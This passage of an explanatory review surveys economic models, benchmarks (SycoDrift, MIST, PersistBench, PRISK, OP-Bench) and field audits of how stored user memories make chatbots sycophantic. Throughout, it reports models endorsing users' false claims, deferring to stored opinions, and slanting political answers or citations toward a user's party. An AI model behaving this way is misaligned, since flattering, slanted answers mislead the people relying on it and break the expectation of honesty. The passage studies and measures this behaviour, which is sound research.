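Hörner and Onuchic apply the reputation idea to chatbots. In their model, a human evaluator compares two chatbots' answers to one question. One chatbot is "grounded", meaning it has the source or data it needs to answer correctly. The other lacks this information and bluffs. Each is rewarded only if the evaluator picks its answer. She doesn't know the correct answer, but she has enough background knowledge to reject some answers as implausible.

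The correct answer lies on a scale from −1 to 1, and the user can use her background knowledge to estimate it to within some margin. If the margin is 0.5, a bluff in the middle of the scale will seem plausible to her half the time, and a bluff at either end only a quarter of the time. If she chooses at random whenever both chatbots' answers seem plausible, the bluffing chatbot does best by giving answers near the middle. Hörner and Onuchic interpret this as a form of sycophancy, since these are the answers she was already inclined to accept.

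She can remove the incentive by favoring the less expected answer in those ties. One rule that works is to pick an answer at the very end of the scale five times in six when both seem plausible. The bluffing chatbot then gains nothing by playing safe, and the grounded one does best by telling the truth. She loses nothing, because she departs from the coin toss only when she has no idea which answer is better.

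This result is more hopeful than Gentzkow and Shapiro's because the reward works differently. If each chatbot's reward depends only on how credible it seems, two equally plausible answers must get equal rewards, and a chatbot does best by bluffing with the answer users expect. A forced choice between two answers lets the evaluator favour the surprising one. By that logic, side-by-side comparison should produce less pandering than asking users to score one answer at a time.

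This prediction depends on evaluators breaking ties in favour of surprising answers, and Hörner and Onuchic offer no evidence that they do. Their game also has other equilibria, including one in which the answers carry no information. Pandering returns when correct answers cluster tightly around the expected one, or when one chatbot starts with a better reputation. In the second case, the trusted chatbot bluffs more cautiously, so a well-known assistant that lacks the facts would be more likely than its rival to give people the answer they expect.

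Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, study suppliers with aims of their own, such as a drug company whose medical chatbot favours the company's products. Suppliers commit to how their models will converse, and each user then picks the one that serves her best. Collina and colleagues compare a market in which suppliers can treat each user differently, such as through memory, with one in which each supplier offers all users the same model.

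Personalization helps users in this model, provided that each supplier's interests can be separated by user and some weighted combination of the suppliers' interests in a given user equals her own. Under this condition, every equilibrium gives her nearly what she would get from a perfectly aligned model with the information that all the suppliers share. If each supplier instead offers one model to everyone, the same market can reach an equilibrium in which the chatbots reveal almost nothing useful. A supplier may withhold a fact from all users because it dislikes what some of them would do with it. Using opinion surveys, with demographic groups as users and real language models as suppliers, Collina and colleagues found that their condition held approximately, though less well for some groups.

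This seems to contradict the example in which memory brought slant because users have different aims in the two. In Collina and colleagues' model, a user's payoff depends only on her actions and the facts. She gets no pleasure from agreement, so companies compete for her by giving her better information. She also chooses after trying the assistants and learning how useful each one is. That is realistic for someone who wants help with a spreadsheet, but Ruth can't easily find out which assistant has told her the truth about minimum wages.

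None of these economic models measures how sycophantic chatbots actually are. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann gave the same opening messages to 54 language models from eight companies, in addition to the one in their experiment, and had Claude Sonnet 4 count the points for and against the user's initial leaning. They conclude that the model in their experiment was typical and that leading models are not becoming more sycophantic over time. This counts against the simple view that competition steadily increases sycophancy. But the messages were sent without a stored user profile, so the comparison can't show whether memory has made chatbots more agreeable to the people who use them every day.

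### What holds slant back when nobody else sees the answer

In the reputation model, the main protection is that people sometimes find out who was right. Take the user who is 80% sure of R, and suppose that the company is 90% sure the truth is L. If the truth comes out, a source that reported wrongly can't be perfect, so her belief that it is perfect falls to zero. A source that reported correctly rises to 62.5%. A company that cares about its average standing with her will still report R unless the truth comes out more than about 36% of the time. If the company is only 70% sure of L, the figure is about 52%. (Both figures assume that she takes reports at face value.)

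Many of the questions people ask an assistant easily pass that threshold, because users soon find out whether code runs or a recipe works. Whether a higher minimum wage would reduce employment in Ruth's state is harder to check. The effect may take years to measure, economists will dispute the measurement, and she is unlikely to connect it with the assistant's answer. Later events are also unlikely to expose an answer that is slanted only in which facts it includes.

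Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less bias where consumers get independent evidence. They also find that competition between separately owned outlets can reduce bias, because a rival can expose an error that would otherwise go unnoticed. Mullainathan and Shleifer agree that a second source can help, but only if a reader consults both. A newspaper that slants upward omits bad news and one that slants downward omits good news, so someone who reads both gets all the facts. If both slant in the same direction, the reader learns only what the less slanted one printed.

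Personalization weakens this protection. If Ruth checks one assistant's answer with a second that also knows her opinions, both are likely to leave out the same studies, and she may take their agreement as confirmation. Readers benefit in the newspaper model because the same newsstand also sells newspapers written for other people. To get the same benefit, Ruth would have to turn memory off, ask in a temporary chat, or compare her answer with the union organiser's. These steps are easy, but she has to suspect a slant before she takes them.

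Reputation can encourage or restrain agreement, depending on who is judging. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, the assistant gains by agreeing with Ruth because she then thinks better of it. Outsiders' opinions could restrain the assistant, as they restrain a newspaper, which any critic or competitor can buy and read. But outsiders can only approximate what one user sees in a private chat, by setting up test accounts with invented histories or persuading users to share their logs.

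The preferred slant of $v/3$ in the earlier example assumed that the user feels the full cost of slanted answers. Mullainathan and Shleifer base that cost on the assumption that readers dislike blatant slanting, at least in the long run. A user who never sees the unslanted answer may feel only part of the cost. If she feels a quarter of it, the slant she likes most rises from a third of the way toward her opinion to two thirds. Mullainathan and Shleifer add that their results would be the same if the cost fell on the newspaper, through its reputation. For private chats, the company's share of the cost probably matters more, and it depends on how often outsiders test the product and publish what they find.

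## Benchmarks that add a stored profile to a fixed question

Outsiders can test an assistant for mirroring without access to anyone's private chats. They write a profile of an imaginary user, place it in the model's input along with a question, and compare the answer with the no-context baseline. A benchmark is a fixed set of such questions with a fixed way of grading the answers.

A grader judges whether each answer, with and without the profile, is sycophantic. (The grader is usually another language model, because a benchmark produces far more answers than people can read.) If $a_i$ is 1 for a sycophantic answer to question $i$ and 0 for any other answer, the average effect of the profile over $N$ questions is

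$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{\text{profile}} - a_i^{\text{no profile}}\right)$$

Each question acts as its own control, so the result can't come from one side having the more leading questions.

Benchmarks with roughly this design have produced very different results. In one, adding a profile raises unwarranted agreement by 7 percentage points. In another, most models fail more than 90% of cases.

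### A matching profile and a stranger's profile

The best-controlled of these experiments comes from Meta. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measure inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses a user's claim, preference or view of themselves that it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. One of the paper's three studies adds profiles to fixed questions, and the other two concern training.

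Their dataset, SycoDrift, contains 3,298 probes. Each is a single message from one of 953 invented users, making a claim about facts, morals, the user herself, her work or the nature of AI. Many also apply pressure, such as flattery or an appeal to authority. Each claim is labelled in advance as false, contested or impossible to verify, and the grader uses the label to decide whether the claim deserves a challenge. The grader matched the majority of three human raters on 92% of 299 answers.

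Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave the probes to 14 models under 13 conditions. In the baseline condition, the model saw only the message. The other conditions added a one-paragraph profile, a conversation of 32,000 tokens (very roughly 24,000 words), or both.

| What came before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Matching profile, directly before it | +6.97 |
| Matching profile, then a long conversation with the same persona | +3.53 |
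| Matching profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Long conversation with a persona, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Profile of a different persona | Little change |
| Long technical conversation, no profile | −1.45 |

The stranger's profile tests whether any description of a person makes models more agreeable. For Ruth, it might describe a retired teacher with no interest in wages. This profile has the same form as her own and is just as personal, but it barely changed the rate. The 6.97 points therefore depend on the profile fitting the person who makes the claim.

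The technical conversation consists of unrelated questions and answers about mathematics, science and coding. It tests whether a long input alone makes a model more compliant. The rate fell slightly, so length does not explain the higher rates after persona conversations.

Placing the technical conversation between the profile and the message tests whether distance weakens the profile's effect. The profile still added 3.87 points compared with the same conversation without it, a little over half its original effect. It added only 1.82 points after a long conversation with the matching persona, but that conversation may already have contained much of the same information. A product that inserts a profile at the start of each chat might therefore mirror the user most in answering the first question.

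A long conversation with a different persona also raised agreement, although a different persona's profile did not. This doesn't fit the idea that only a matching user matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute the increase to the broader social context, but the models may instead have copied the tone of the assistant's earlier replies, which a profile doesn't contain.

The matching profile raised the rate in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without any profile, the models' rates already ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so the choice of model made more difference than the profile did. The user's manner also made more difference than the profile. Without a profile, models agreed inappropriately on 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and on 14.0% from users who invited it. The profile added about as much when a mistake could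 do serious harm (6.99 points) as when the stakes were moderate (6.94).

### What disappears between a conversation and a memory

Meta's experiment supplied a finished profile, whereas *Recalling Too Well*, by Bensal and colleagues, tested the software that turns conversations into stored memories. The researchers work for Writer, which sells AI software to businesses. The three memory systems they tested (Mem0, MemOS and Zep) belong to other companies.

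The MIST benchmark starts from 598 existing multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and morals. For each one, a language model invents a misconception that would lead a user to a particular wrong answer. Two models then act out a short conversation in which the user expresses it. The model under test answers the question with no context, with the whole conversation, or with only the snippets that a memory system extracted from the conversation. The sycophancy rate is the share of questions on which the model answers correctly with no context but gives the user's wrong answer when it has the conversation or snippets.

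The whole conversation and the memory snippets are based on the same misconception, so comparing them isolates the effect of the memory system. On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched to the user's answer 5.7% of the time with the whole conversation, compared with 18.1% (Zep), 34.3% (MemOS) and 41.2% (Mem0) with memory snippets. On science and medicine, it switched 1.1% of the time with the whole conversation and 2.6% to 3.7% with snippets.

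The paper's summary reports an increase of "up to 40%", which appears to mean percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, went from 1.6% with the conversation to 40.2% with Mem0.

Bensal and colleagues used moral dilemmas on which people strongly agreed about the right action. This weakens the objection that moral questions are an unfair test because a model could reasonably apply the user's values after reading about them. The model also rarely deferred to those values when it could see them in the full conversation.

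They varied the conversations to check their diagnosis that extraction loses the assistant's corrections. When the assistant challenged the misconception instead of supporting it, sycophancy on the moral questions fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, but only from 43.7% to 42.1% with Mem0. When the user then accepted the correction, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%, evidently because Mem0 recorded the user's change of mind far better than the assistant's objection.

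A second test separated the stored text from the way the prompt introduced it. The table gives sycophancy rates on the moral questions.

| Text supplied to the model | Minimal prompt | Prompt that presents the text as memories |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| Extracted snippets | 27.7% | 31.2% |

With a minimal prompt, replacing the conversation with snippets more than doubled the rate, which supports the diagnosis. But labelling the whole conversation a memory also raised the rate by almost nine points, even though the conversation still contained every correction. Better extraction would therefore solve only part of the problem.

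Prose summaries of the conversations produced less sycophancy than the snippets at every length the researchers tried, and shorter summaries were not consistently worse than longer ones. The problem therefore seems to be which details the software discards, rather than the loss of detail in itself.

Stored beliefs also influenced models when the user was right. On moral questions that a model had first answered wrongly, a correct belief stored in Mem0 moved it to the right answer about 87% of the time, compared with 72% when the belief came from the conversation itself. A fix that makes models ignore memories would also prevent these corrections.

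### Failure rates near 100%

The most alarming figures come from *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models for two kinds of failure. In cross-domain leakage, a memory from one part of a user's life affects an answer about another part, where it is irrelevant. In memory-induced sycophancy, the answer to a neutral question defers to a belief or self-image in the user's stored memories. The median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 97% for sycophancy. GPT-5.2 had the lowest sycophancy rate, at 59%. The rate was 87.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 100% for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.

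These rates don't describe ordinary conversations, because the search used to build the benchmark favored unusually difficult cases. One language model proposed combinations of memories and a question, another scored how badly three target models handled them, and the search procedure developed the most damaging combinations further. Other models and human reviewers then screened the results. Pulipaka and colleagues consider the 200 sycophancy cases close to real use, but the reviewers could only confirm that a case was plausible.

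The scoring is also strict: each model answers three times, and one bad answer counts as a failure. If the three answers are independent attempts, a 97% failure rate implies that between 69% and 97% of single answers are bad. That is still high, and switching the memories off reduced sycophancy substantially, so the memories contributed. Human judges ranked eight of the models in nearly the same order as the automated grader did, which supports the comparisons between models better than it supports the failure rates.

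*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average "degradation" of 61.7% in sycophantic bias across 13 models on its benchmark, PRISK. The figure is a fall in points on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is full resistance to sycophancy, and doesn't mean that 61.7% more answers were sycophantic. The published scores average 86.9 with no context and 25.3 with both a profile and retrieved memories.

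The profile caused most of the fall. The average was 30.9 with a profile alone and 67.3 with memories alone. But the grader scores how far an answer drifts toward the user's preferences compared with a general answer, which may partly explain why nine of the 13 models scored above 99 with no context. The scale is better at detecting movement than at saying whether an answer is wrong. (The paper's text also credits one of the steepest falls, from 55.1 to 0.9, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whereas its table of results gives those figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro.)

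In a further experiment with PRISK, Wang and colleagues reversed the preference in the user's profile, so that someone who favoured A now favoured B, and 94.8% of the answers switched sides. This is strong evidence that the models were following the stored preference. When the researchers tried 20 different profiles on questions that had produced sycophancy, however, 57.8% of the questions produced it with at least three-quarters of the profiles. One possible explanation is that the question largely determines whether a model will be sycophantic, while the profile determines which side it takes.

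In *OP-Bench* (2026), Hu, Long and colleagues test six models with four ways of adding memory, using 1,700 questions based on long dialogues. They look for irrelevant personal references, repetitive answers and sycophancy. Combined scores were 26.2% to 61.1% lower with memory than without, but sycophancy makes up only a third of that score.

Scores for resisting sycophancy still fell sharply with memory. GPT-4o mini's score for resisting false factual claims fell from 81.0 out of 100 without memory to between 37.8 and 44.4 with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 88.6 to between 55.8 and 62.0. Hu and colleagues conclude that more elaborate memory systems do more damage overall, but on GPT-4o mini's sycophancy scores, a simple search over past dialogue did about as badly as the elaborate systems.

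They also examined attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of its input. Per token, the memories received more than twice as much attention as the user's question. Attention weights don't reliably show why a model gives an answer, but this result fits the idea that models treat a memory as something they are supposed to use.

### Why the numbers differ so much

GPT-5.2 had a sycophancy rate of 3.5% on MIST's science questions with Mem0, 41.2% on MIST's moral questions with the same memory system, and 59% on PersistBench. Because one model's rate varies this much, newer or better models can't account for most of the spread in results. The tests differ in where the user's opinion appears and what counts as a failure.

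| Benchmark | Where the model finds the user's opinion | What the grader measures | Example result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycoDrift | In the message, with or without a profile | Unwarranted agreement in one answer | +7 points from a matching profile |
| MIST | In the earlier conversation or the memories | A switch from the right answer to the user's wrong one | 5.7% to 41.2% (GPT-5.2, moral questions, Mem0) |
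| PersistBench | In the memories only | At least one bad answer in three | 97% median failure rate |
| PRISK | Mainly in the profile | Drift toward the user's preferences | 61.7-point average fall in resistance |
| OP-Bench, factual claims | In the question, which fits the stored profile | Resistance to a false claim | 81.0 to 37.8–44.4 (GPT-4o mini) |

In SycoDrift, the user states her claim even when there is no profile. Some models agree with it straight away, and the profile can only add to that agreement. SycoDrift therefore estimates how much a profile adds once a user has stated her opinion. PersistBench tests what happens when only the memories reveal the user's opinion, so removing them removes every sign of it. Ruth's Monday question, which mentions no opinion, is closer to PersistBench, though nobody selected it for its ability to mislead a model.

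The strength of the planted belief also matters. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models profiles that described users' age, work, education and personality but contained no planted opinions. A grader compared each personalized answer with a generic one, so 50% means no difference. When users asked whether they had behaved badly, the grader judged the personalized answer more emotionally validating in 63.8% of comparisons, but no more likely to shift the blame (50.3%).

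When users asked for personal advice, personalized answers accepted the user's account of the problem less often than generic ones did. The personalized answer was the more accepting one in only 26.8% of comparisons. A profile doesn't have to produce agreement, because a model can use it to question the user's assumptions.

Personalization had the opposite effect in debates. After a user disagreed with the model's argument, the personalized reply was more open to the user's position in 72.6% of comparisons. In a check with one model, demographic details alone had this effect, but neutral text unrelated to the user did not. Kelley and Riedl suggest that models act more independently as advisers than as peers. However, the two settings also differed in other ways, including whether the user had openly challenged the model, so the role may not be the cause.

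Claude Haiku 4.5 became no more accepting of users' framing on the moral questions in this study, but its resistance score in PRISK fell from 52.1 to 6.4 when it received a profile. The PRISK profiles included a stated preference, and the grader checked whether answers moved toward it, which may help explain the difference.

Grading adds further uncertainty. MIST's multiple-choice answers can be scored without judgment, but the other benchmarks use language models as graders. Human reviewers agreed with the PRISK grader's sycophancy judgments 84.8% of the time. In Meta's experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro was both a grader and one of the models tested, and a model may prefer its own style of answer.

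Of these figures, Meta's 7 points is the most defensible estimate of an average effect, because it comes from matched comparisons, single answers and a definition that allows for warranted agreement. It applies to users who state a claim. When users don't state their opinions, there is strong evidence that models follow a stored view, but existing benchmarks don't measure how often this happens in normal use.

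### Repairs to memory systems

Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0, which had been the most consistently sycophantic system. They added a prompt warning that memories may contain opinions or misconceptions, made the system extract memories from the assistant's turns as well as the user's, and replaced extraction with a prose summary of the whole conversation. They also checked whether the system could still answer questions about long past dialogues.

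| Version of the memory system | Sycophancy, moral questions | Sycophancy, science and medicine | Accuracy on past dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 unchanged | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| Warning in the prompt | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Assistant's turns included | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Prose summary | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

The summary worked best and preserved recall, so a memory system doesn't have to be as sycophantic as Mem0 was. But the moral sycophancy rate was still about twice the 6.1% that models showed with the full conversation. The summary method also couldn't update earlier summaries, so contradictions could build up over months of use. To include the assistant's turns, the researchers had to relabel them as the user's, so the system often stored a misconception and its correction as a single confused opinion held by the user. They tested these fixes only on Mem0, and no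 independent team has confirmed them.

Filtering memories for relevance, a more obvious fix, is poorly suited to preventing opinion-mirroring. A memory such as "Opposes minimum-wage increase" is highly relevant to a question about the minimum wage, so a relevance filter will let it through. When Pulipaka and colleagues had a language model choose which memories to supply, leakage fell from 50% to 31% but sycophancy hardly changed. A filter based on similarity between the memory and the question cut sycophancy from 88% to 14% at its strictest setting. But the models then failed on 97% of cases where a memory would have helped, up from 20%, which is close to having no memory at all.

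Asking the model to think first has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues had five models consider whether the profile and memories were necessary before answering. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for resisting irrelevant personal references rose from 15.6 to 91.0. Without this step, it had told a retired police officer that economists use GDP much as police use crime statistics. Its score for resisting sycophancy reached only 42.5, and the other four models ended between 21 and 56 on that measure. Hu and colleagues tried five ways of ranking, checking or condensing memories after retrieval. The most effective improved their combined score by up to 20%, but the methods that helped most tended to make the system worse at using memories it needed.

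Separating opinions from other information seems more promising. The best-balanced prompt in PersistBench told models to judge how relevant each memory was and never to treat a user's beliefs or controversial opinions as fact. Pulipaka and colleagues also recommend keeping inappropriate memories out of storage, much as Claude's default settings now do for political views. Their experiments changed only prompts and retrieval, so they don't show how well that would work.

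A filter may also be unable to recognise a harmful memory from its wording, since a belief that misleads a model on one question may be harmless or useful on another. Bensal and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict which questions a model would get wrong once it had memories, and most performed poorly.

### What an invented user cannot show

Invented users have unusually clear opinions, and the questions are matched to them. SycoDrift's probes, for instance, deliberately touch on matters the persona cares about. Real memories are patchier, and much of their content is unrelated to the next question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think their estimates probably overstate the effect in ordinary use for this reason. They also note that the estimates could be too low, because their users send one scripted message and never respond to what the model says. In a real chat, an agreeable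 answer could lead the user to state her view more strongly, which might draw still more agreement.

The benchmarks also test models or separate memory systems, not finished consumer products. PersistBench imitates the way such products insert memories, and MIST uses memory software that businesses can buy, but neither includes everything that ChatGPT or Claude does to select, store and display memories. A model could therefore do better than it did on PersistBench in a product that never stores the kind of belief that causes trouble, or worse in one that stores too much.

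These benchmarks do little to test political opinions separately. Only 40 of PersistBench's 200 sycophancy cases concern ideology, and SycoDrift groups its claims into much broader subjects. A false claim about medicine is easier to grade than the order in which an answer presents studies on wages, so the benchmarks provide the least evidence about the slanted summaries that Ruth would find hardest to notice.

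Most importantly, an invented user has no beliefs to change. PRISK's reversal experiment supports one assumption behind the ten-session calculation, that a stored preference pushes answers in a consistent direction, but it can't show whether a person who read ten such answers would notice the lean, discount it or become more certain. Jain and colleagues' study uses real chat histories instead of invented profiles, but it also leaves open how the answers affect users' beliefs.

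## Studies that use real people's conversations and accounts

Real chat histories contain much less politics than benchmark profiles do. When Jain and colleagues gave 38 American students a chatbot for about two weeks, the students asked it about budgets, coursework, house cleaning, R code and the health of dairy calves. Each student sent between 14 and 277 queries, 90 on average, in one continuous conversation that averaged about 34,000 tokens.

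The students came from 11 colleges. Seventeen called themselves liberal or very liberal, eleven conservative or very conservative, and ten moderate. Their chatbot ran on GPT 4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model. Afterwards the researchers asked several models new questions, with and without a student's history in the input. The histories were real, but the students hadn't asked the test questions themselves.

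### Advice for people who were in the wrong

The ten advice scenarios came from the Reddit forum where strangers judge each other's conduct, and in every case the forum had decided the writer was wrong. The researchers used ChatGPT to cut each post to about 100 words and remove the writer's age and gender, so that any of the students could plausibly have sent it. In one scenario, a traveller with a European visa leaves a friend in an airport during a 17-hour delay and goes to a free hotel. In another, a guest brings non-vegan dishes to a vegan's dinner. Most end with a question such as "Was I wrong?"

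GPT-4o graded the answers and counted an answer as sycophantic only if the answer found no fault with the user. An answer that defended the traveller's choice but suggested staying for part of the wait was not counted as sycophantic. The grader matched the majority of three human raters on 81.5% of 300 answers. The human raters agreed with one another only about 75% of the time, so it is hard to judge whether an answer is sycophantic.

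The researchers score each answer 1 if it is sycophantic and 0 if it isn't, then fit a linear regression to these scores. A regression coefficient is therefore a change in the share of sycophantic answers. The "+45%" that Jain and colleagues report for Gemini 2.5 Pro means a rise of 45 percentage points, from 30% of answers to about 75%.

The table shows each model's rate without context and the change, in percentage points, with three kinds of context. "n.s." marks changes that were not statistically significant.

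| Model | No context | Unrelated conversation | Student's conversation | Student's memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9.2 | +11.7 | +45.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −0.6 (n.s.) | +2.1 (n.s.) | +32.7 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −8.8 | +4.9 (n.s.) | +2.8 (n.s.) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15.2 | +24.7 | −6.3 (n.s.) |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5.3 | +4.5 | +16.4 |

The increase for GPT 4.1 Mini looks modest partly because the model already found no fault in 73% of cases without context, which left little room for that figure to rise. The memory profile had a similar proportional effect on Gemini, Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini, reducing each model's critical answers by between half and two thirds compared with no context.

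The coefficients strictly describe only the eight students who were neither men nor liberals, because the regression has separate terms for men and for liberals. Applying those terms to the actual mix of students lowers Gemini's figure to about 42 points, which doesn't change the overall conclusion.

GPT 5.1 is the exception among the newer models, but it may still be affected. An alternative regression in the paper's appendix, which analyses all the contexts together, shows a significant increase of 5.8 points for GPT 5.1 with a memory profile. Llama's results for conversations are the least reliable. It produced gibberish with 38% of the students' conversations and 55% of the unrelated ones, so the researchers left those out.

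The unrelated conversations contained factual questions and writing tasks, and nothing about the student. They raised sycophancy in Gemini and GPT 4.1 Mini about as much as the student's own conversation did, so most of the effect of conversation history in those two models may come from having any long conversation in the input. The choice of comparison matters even more for GPT 5.1, whose sycophancy rate with the student's conversation is about 5 points higher than with no context but about 14 points higher than with an unrelated conversation.

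The memory profiles were no longer than 20 sentences, so length can't explain their effect. But unlike the conversations, they came with an instruction to answer on the basis of the user's personality traits. Jain and colleagues suggest that instructions to personalize may influence sycophancy more than the user's context does. Their data partly support this, since a model's understanding of a student's personality made no significant difference to how often it took the student's side.

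The researchers in this study didn't give any model the same instruction with a stranger's profile, the control that Meta's researchers used to show that a profile had to fit the user. The 45 points therefore measure the combined effect of a stored profile and an instruction to use it. Commercial products may word that instruction more or less carefully. The profiles also described only personality, whereas Columbia Journalism Review reported that real ChatGPT memories include beliefs too.

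### Political explanations that fit the reader

In the political part of the study, the models had to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, including abortion, immigration, taxes and election integrity. Nothing in the prompt revealed an opinion. For election integrity, one answer proposed requiring photo identification at the polls and another paper ballots. Both were reasonable answers, so a model could please a conservative or a liberal just by choosing which policy to explain.

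For each topic, the students read two answers from the same model in random order, one written with their conversation history and one without. The students themselves rated how similar each answer was to their political views on a scale from 1 to 4. To keep the survey short, the researchers used only Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini and didn't test memory profiles.

On average, conversation history made no significant difference (+0.18 points for Claude and −0.04 for GPT 4.1 Mini). But this average combines students whose politics a model could infer with students whose politics it couldn't. The researchers also asked each model to describe the student's political views, and the students rated those descriptions from very inaccurate (−2) to very accurate (+2), with 0 if the model declined to guess. Each extra point of accuracy was associated with answers 0.20 points closer to the student's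 views for Claude and 0.12 points closer for GPT 4.1 Mini. Compared with no guess, a very accurate guess therefore corresponds to answers about 0.4 points closer for Claude and 0.24 points closer for GPT 4.1 Mini.

Claude described the politics of 45% of the students at least somewhat accurately, and GPT 4.1 Mini did so for 71%. These shares are high given how little the students discussed politics. Claude refused to guess for one student because the whole conversation was about statistics and lab results. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred from this kind of evidence that a student was a pragmatic centrist.

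This result fits the idea that a model can mirror a user's view only if it can infer that view. But the evidence is correlational, and students whose views were easy to infer may also have differed in other ways, such as having talked more about public affairs. The regression also lets the accuracy rating affect only the answers written with context, so students who rate everything generously could produce part of the link. A simpler plot of how each student's ratings changed shows a link in the same direction, which makes generous rating less likely to explain all of it.

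The students gave the two answers different ratings in 48% of pairs. That figure is hard to interpret because the study had no comparison pairs in which both answers were written without any history. Those answers would also have differed, since a model rarely writes the same answer twice.

### ChatGPT in the last days before the midterms

Jain and colleagues had to imitate a memory feature because companies don't offer theirs through the API, the interface that lets developers use a model in their own software. An API test and the finished product can give very different results on political questions. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was asked through the API to name one candidate without hedging. It chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers, while the ChatGPT app initially declined to choose anyone. OpenAI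 objected that the API test didn't reflect what people see when they use ChatGPT.

Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP, 2026) avoided this problem by testing ChatGPT in people's own accounts. From October 31 to November 3, 2026, the last days of the midterm campaign, 160 people in five states with competitive Senate races (Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine) installed a browser extension that sent questions to ChatGPT and recorded the answers. Participants could read every answer and hide personal details before sharing it.

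The questions covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice. One was "How have the tariffs affected the country?" In another, the user told ChatGPT that they cared most about the cost of living and asked whom to vote for. The researchers asked participants about their politics separately and never gave ChatGPT those answers, so any information it had about a person's party had to come from earlier chats or other account information.

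Two language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Using judges from different companies gives some protection against one model's political lean or bias towards its own style. Each judge was given all four answers to a question in random order and wasn't told which ones ChatGPT had written with memory on. A personalized answer might still be recognizable if it mentioned something about the user. Both judges could also miss something that a human rater would notice.

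The audit asked each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Call the slant scores with memory $m_1$ and $m_2$, and those without it $n_1$ and $n_2$. In outline, the comparison is

$$\text{extra difference} = \text{average of } |m_i - n_j| \;-\; \text{average of } |m_1 - m_2| \text{ and } |n_1 - n_2|$$

If memory had no effect, all four answers would differ only by chance, and the extra difference would be about zero. This random variation would have looked like personalization in an audit that asked each question only once with each setting.

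The extra difference was 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the slant scores spread), or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. This made the typical gap between two answers about 20% larger. The effect was strongest for local election news, at 0.24 standard deviations. On those questions, answers with and without memory differed by at least one point 38% of the time, compared with 24% for two answers in the same setting.

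The extra difference shows that memory changes the slant, but not in which direction, so CITP also compared the scores with each participant's party. Memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the participant's side (p < .05). The shift was 0.11 for Democrats and 0.08 for Republicans, although the Republican shift was not significant by itself. With memory, an answer was at least a point closer to the participant's party 19% of the time and at least a point further away 14% of the time.

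Memory seems to move individual answers much more than these averages suggest. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, widening the typical gap by 20% takes a shift of about half a standard deviation. Only a fifth of that shift is an average lean toward the user's party. The rest presumably moves answers in opposite directions, for reasons such as the user's interests or location.

### Slant without endorsements

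Before the election, only two of ChatGPT's 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright. Memory did not change the political leaning of the websites it cited or how positively it described each candidate. CITP concludes that the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasise.

That conclusion rests mostly on ruling out other explanations, but one direct sign of it doesn't depend on an AI judge. For Democratic users, turning memory on reduced the share of answers that named the Republican candidate first, from 56% to 48%. For Republican users, the share fell from 59% to 56%, which could be chance and would in any case be a move away from their own side. Users would find this kind of difference hard to notice, since each answer still covers both candidates and cites respectable sources.

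In other conditions, though, a stored note can change which sources a model cites. Hagar (*From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, 2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models one-line memories and five questions about the midterms, with a fixed set of ten search results for each question. The note "The user identifies as a Republican" made the first three citations more right-leaning, by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in one of every five answers. A note that the user was a Democrat had a smaller, non-significant effect.

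A note that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was working on a theory about election integrity also moved citations to the right. With that note, Claude Opus 5.5 cited articles containing false or conspiratorial claims in 54% of its answers, up from 24%. The OpenAI models never cited those articles. (Citing an article doesn't mean endorsing it.)

Hagar's notes stated the user's position bluntly, and the search results contained equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers. In CITP's study, ChatGPT had whatever it had stored about each participant and did its own searching. Less obvious clues had little effect in Hagar's test too. Telling the models that the user was a college professor, a strongly Democratic occupation, or a real estate broker, a strongly Republican one, did not significantly change the balance of sources. A memory that includes Ruth's café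 but not her opinion of the minimum wage may therefore have little effect on which sources she sees, although it could still affect how an answer uses them.

### The same questions after the vote

Princeton CITP (2026) repeated the experiment from November 11 to 14 with 167 users in the same five states. It put some questions in the past tense, so that participants asked whom they should have voted for.

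| Result | Before the vote (160 users) | After the vote (167 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra difference from memory | 0.12 SD (p < .001) | 0.16 SD (p < .001) |
| Shift toward the user's party | 0.10 SD (p < .05) | 0.08 SD (p = .07) |
| Voting-advice answers that named a candidate | 2 of 576 | 34 of 616 |
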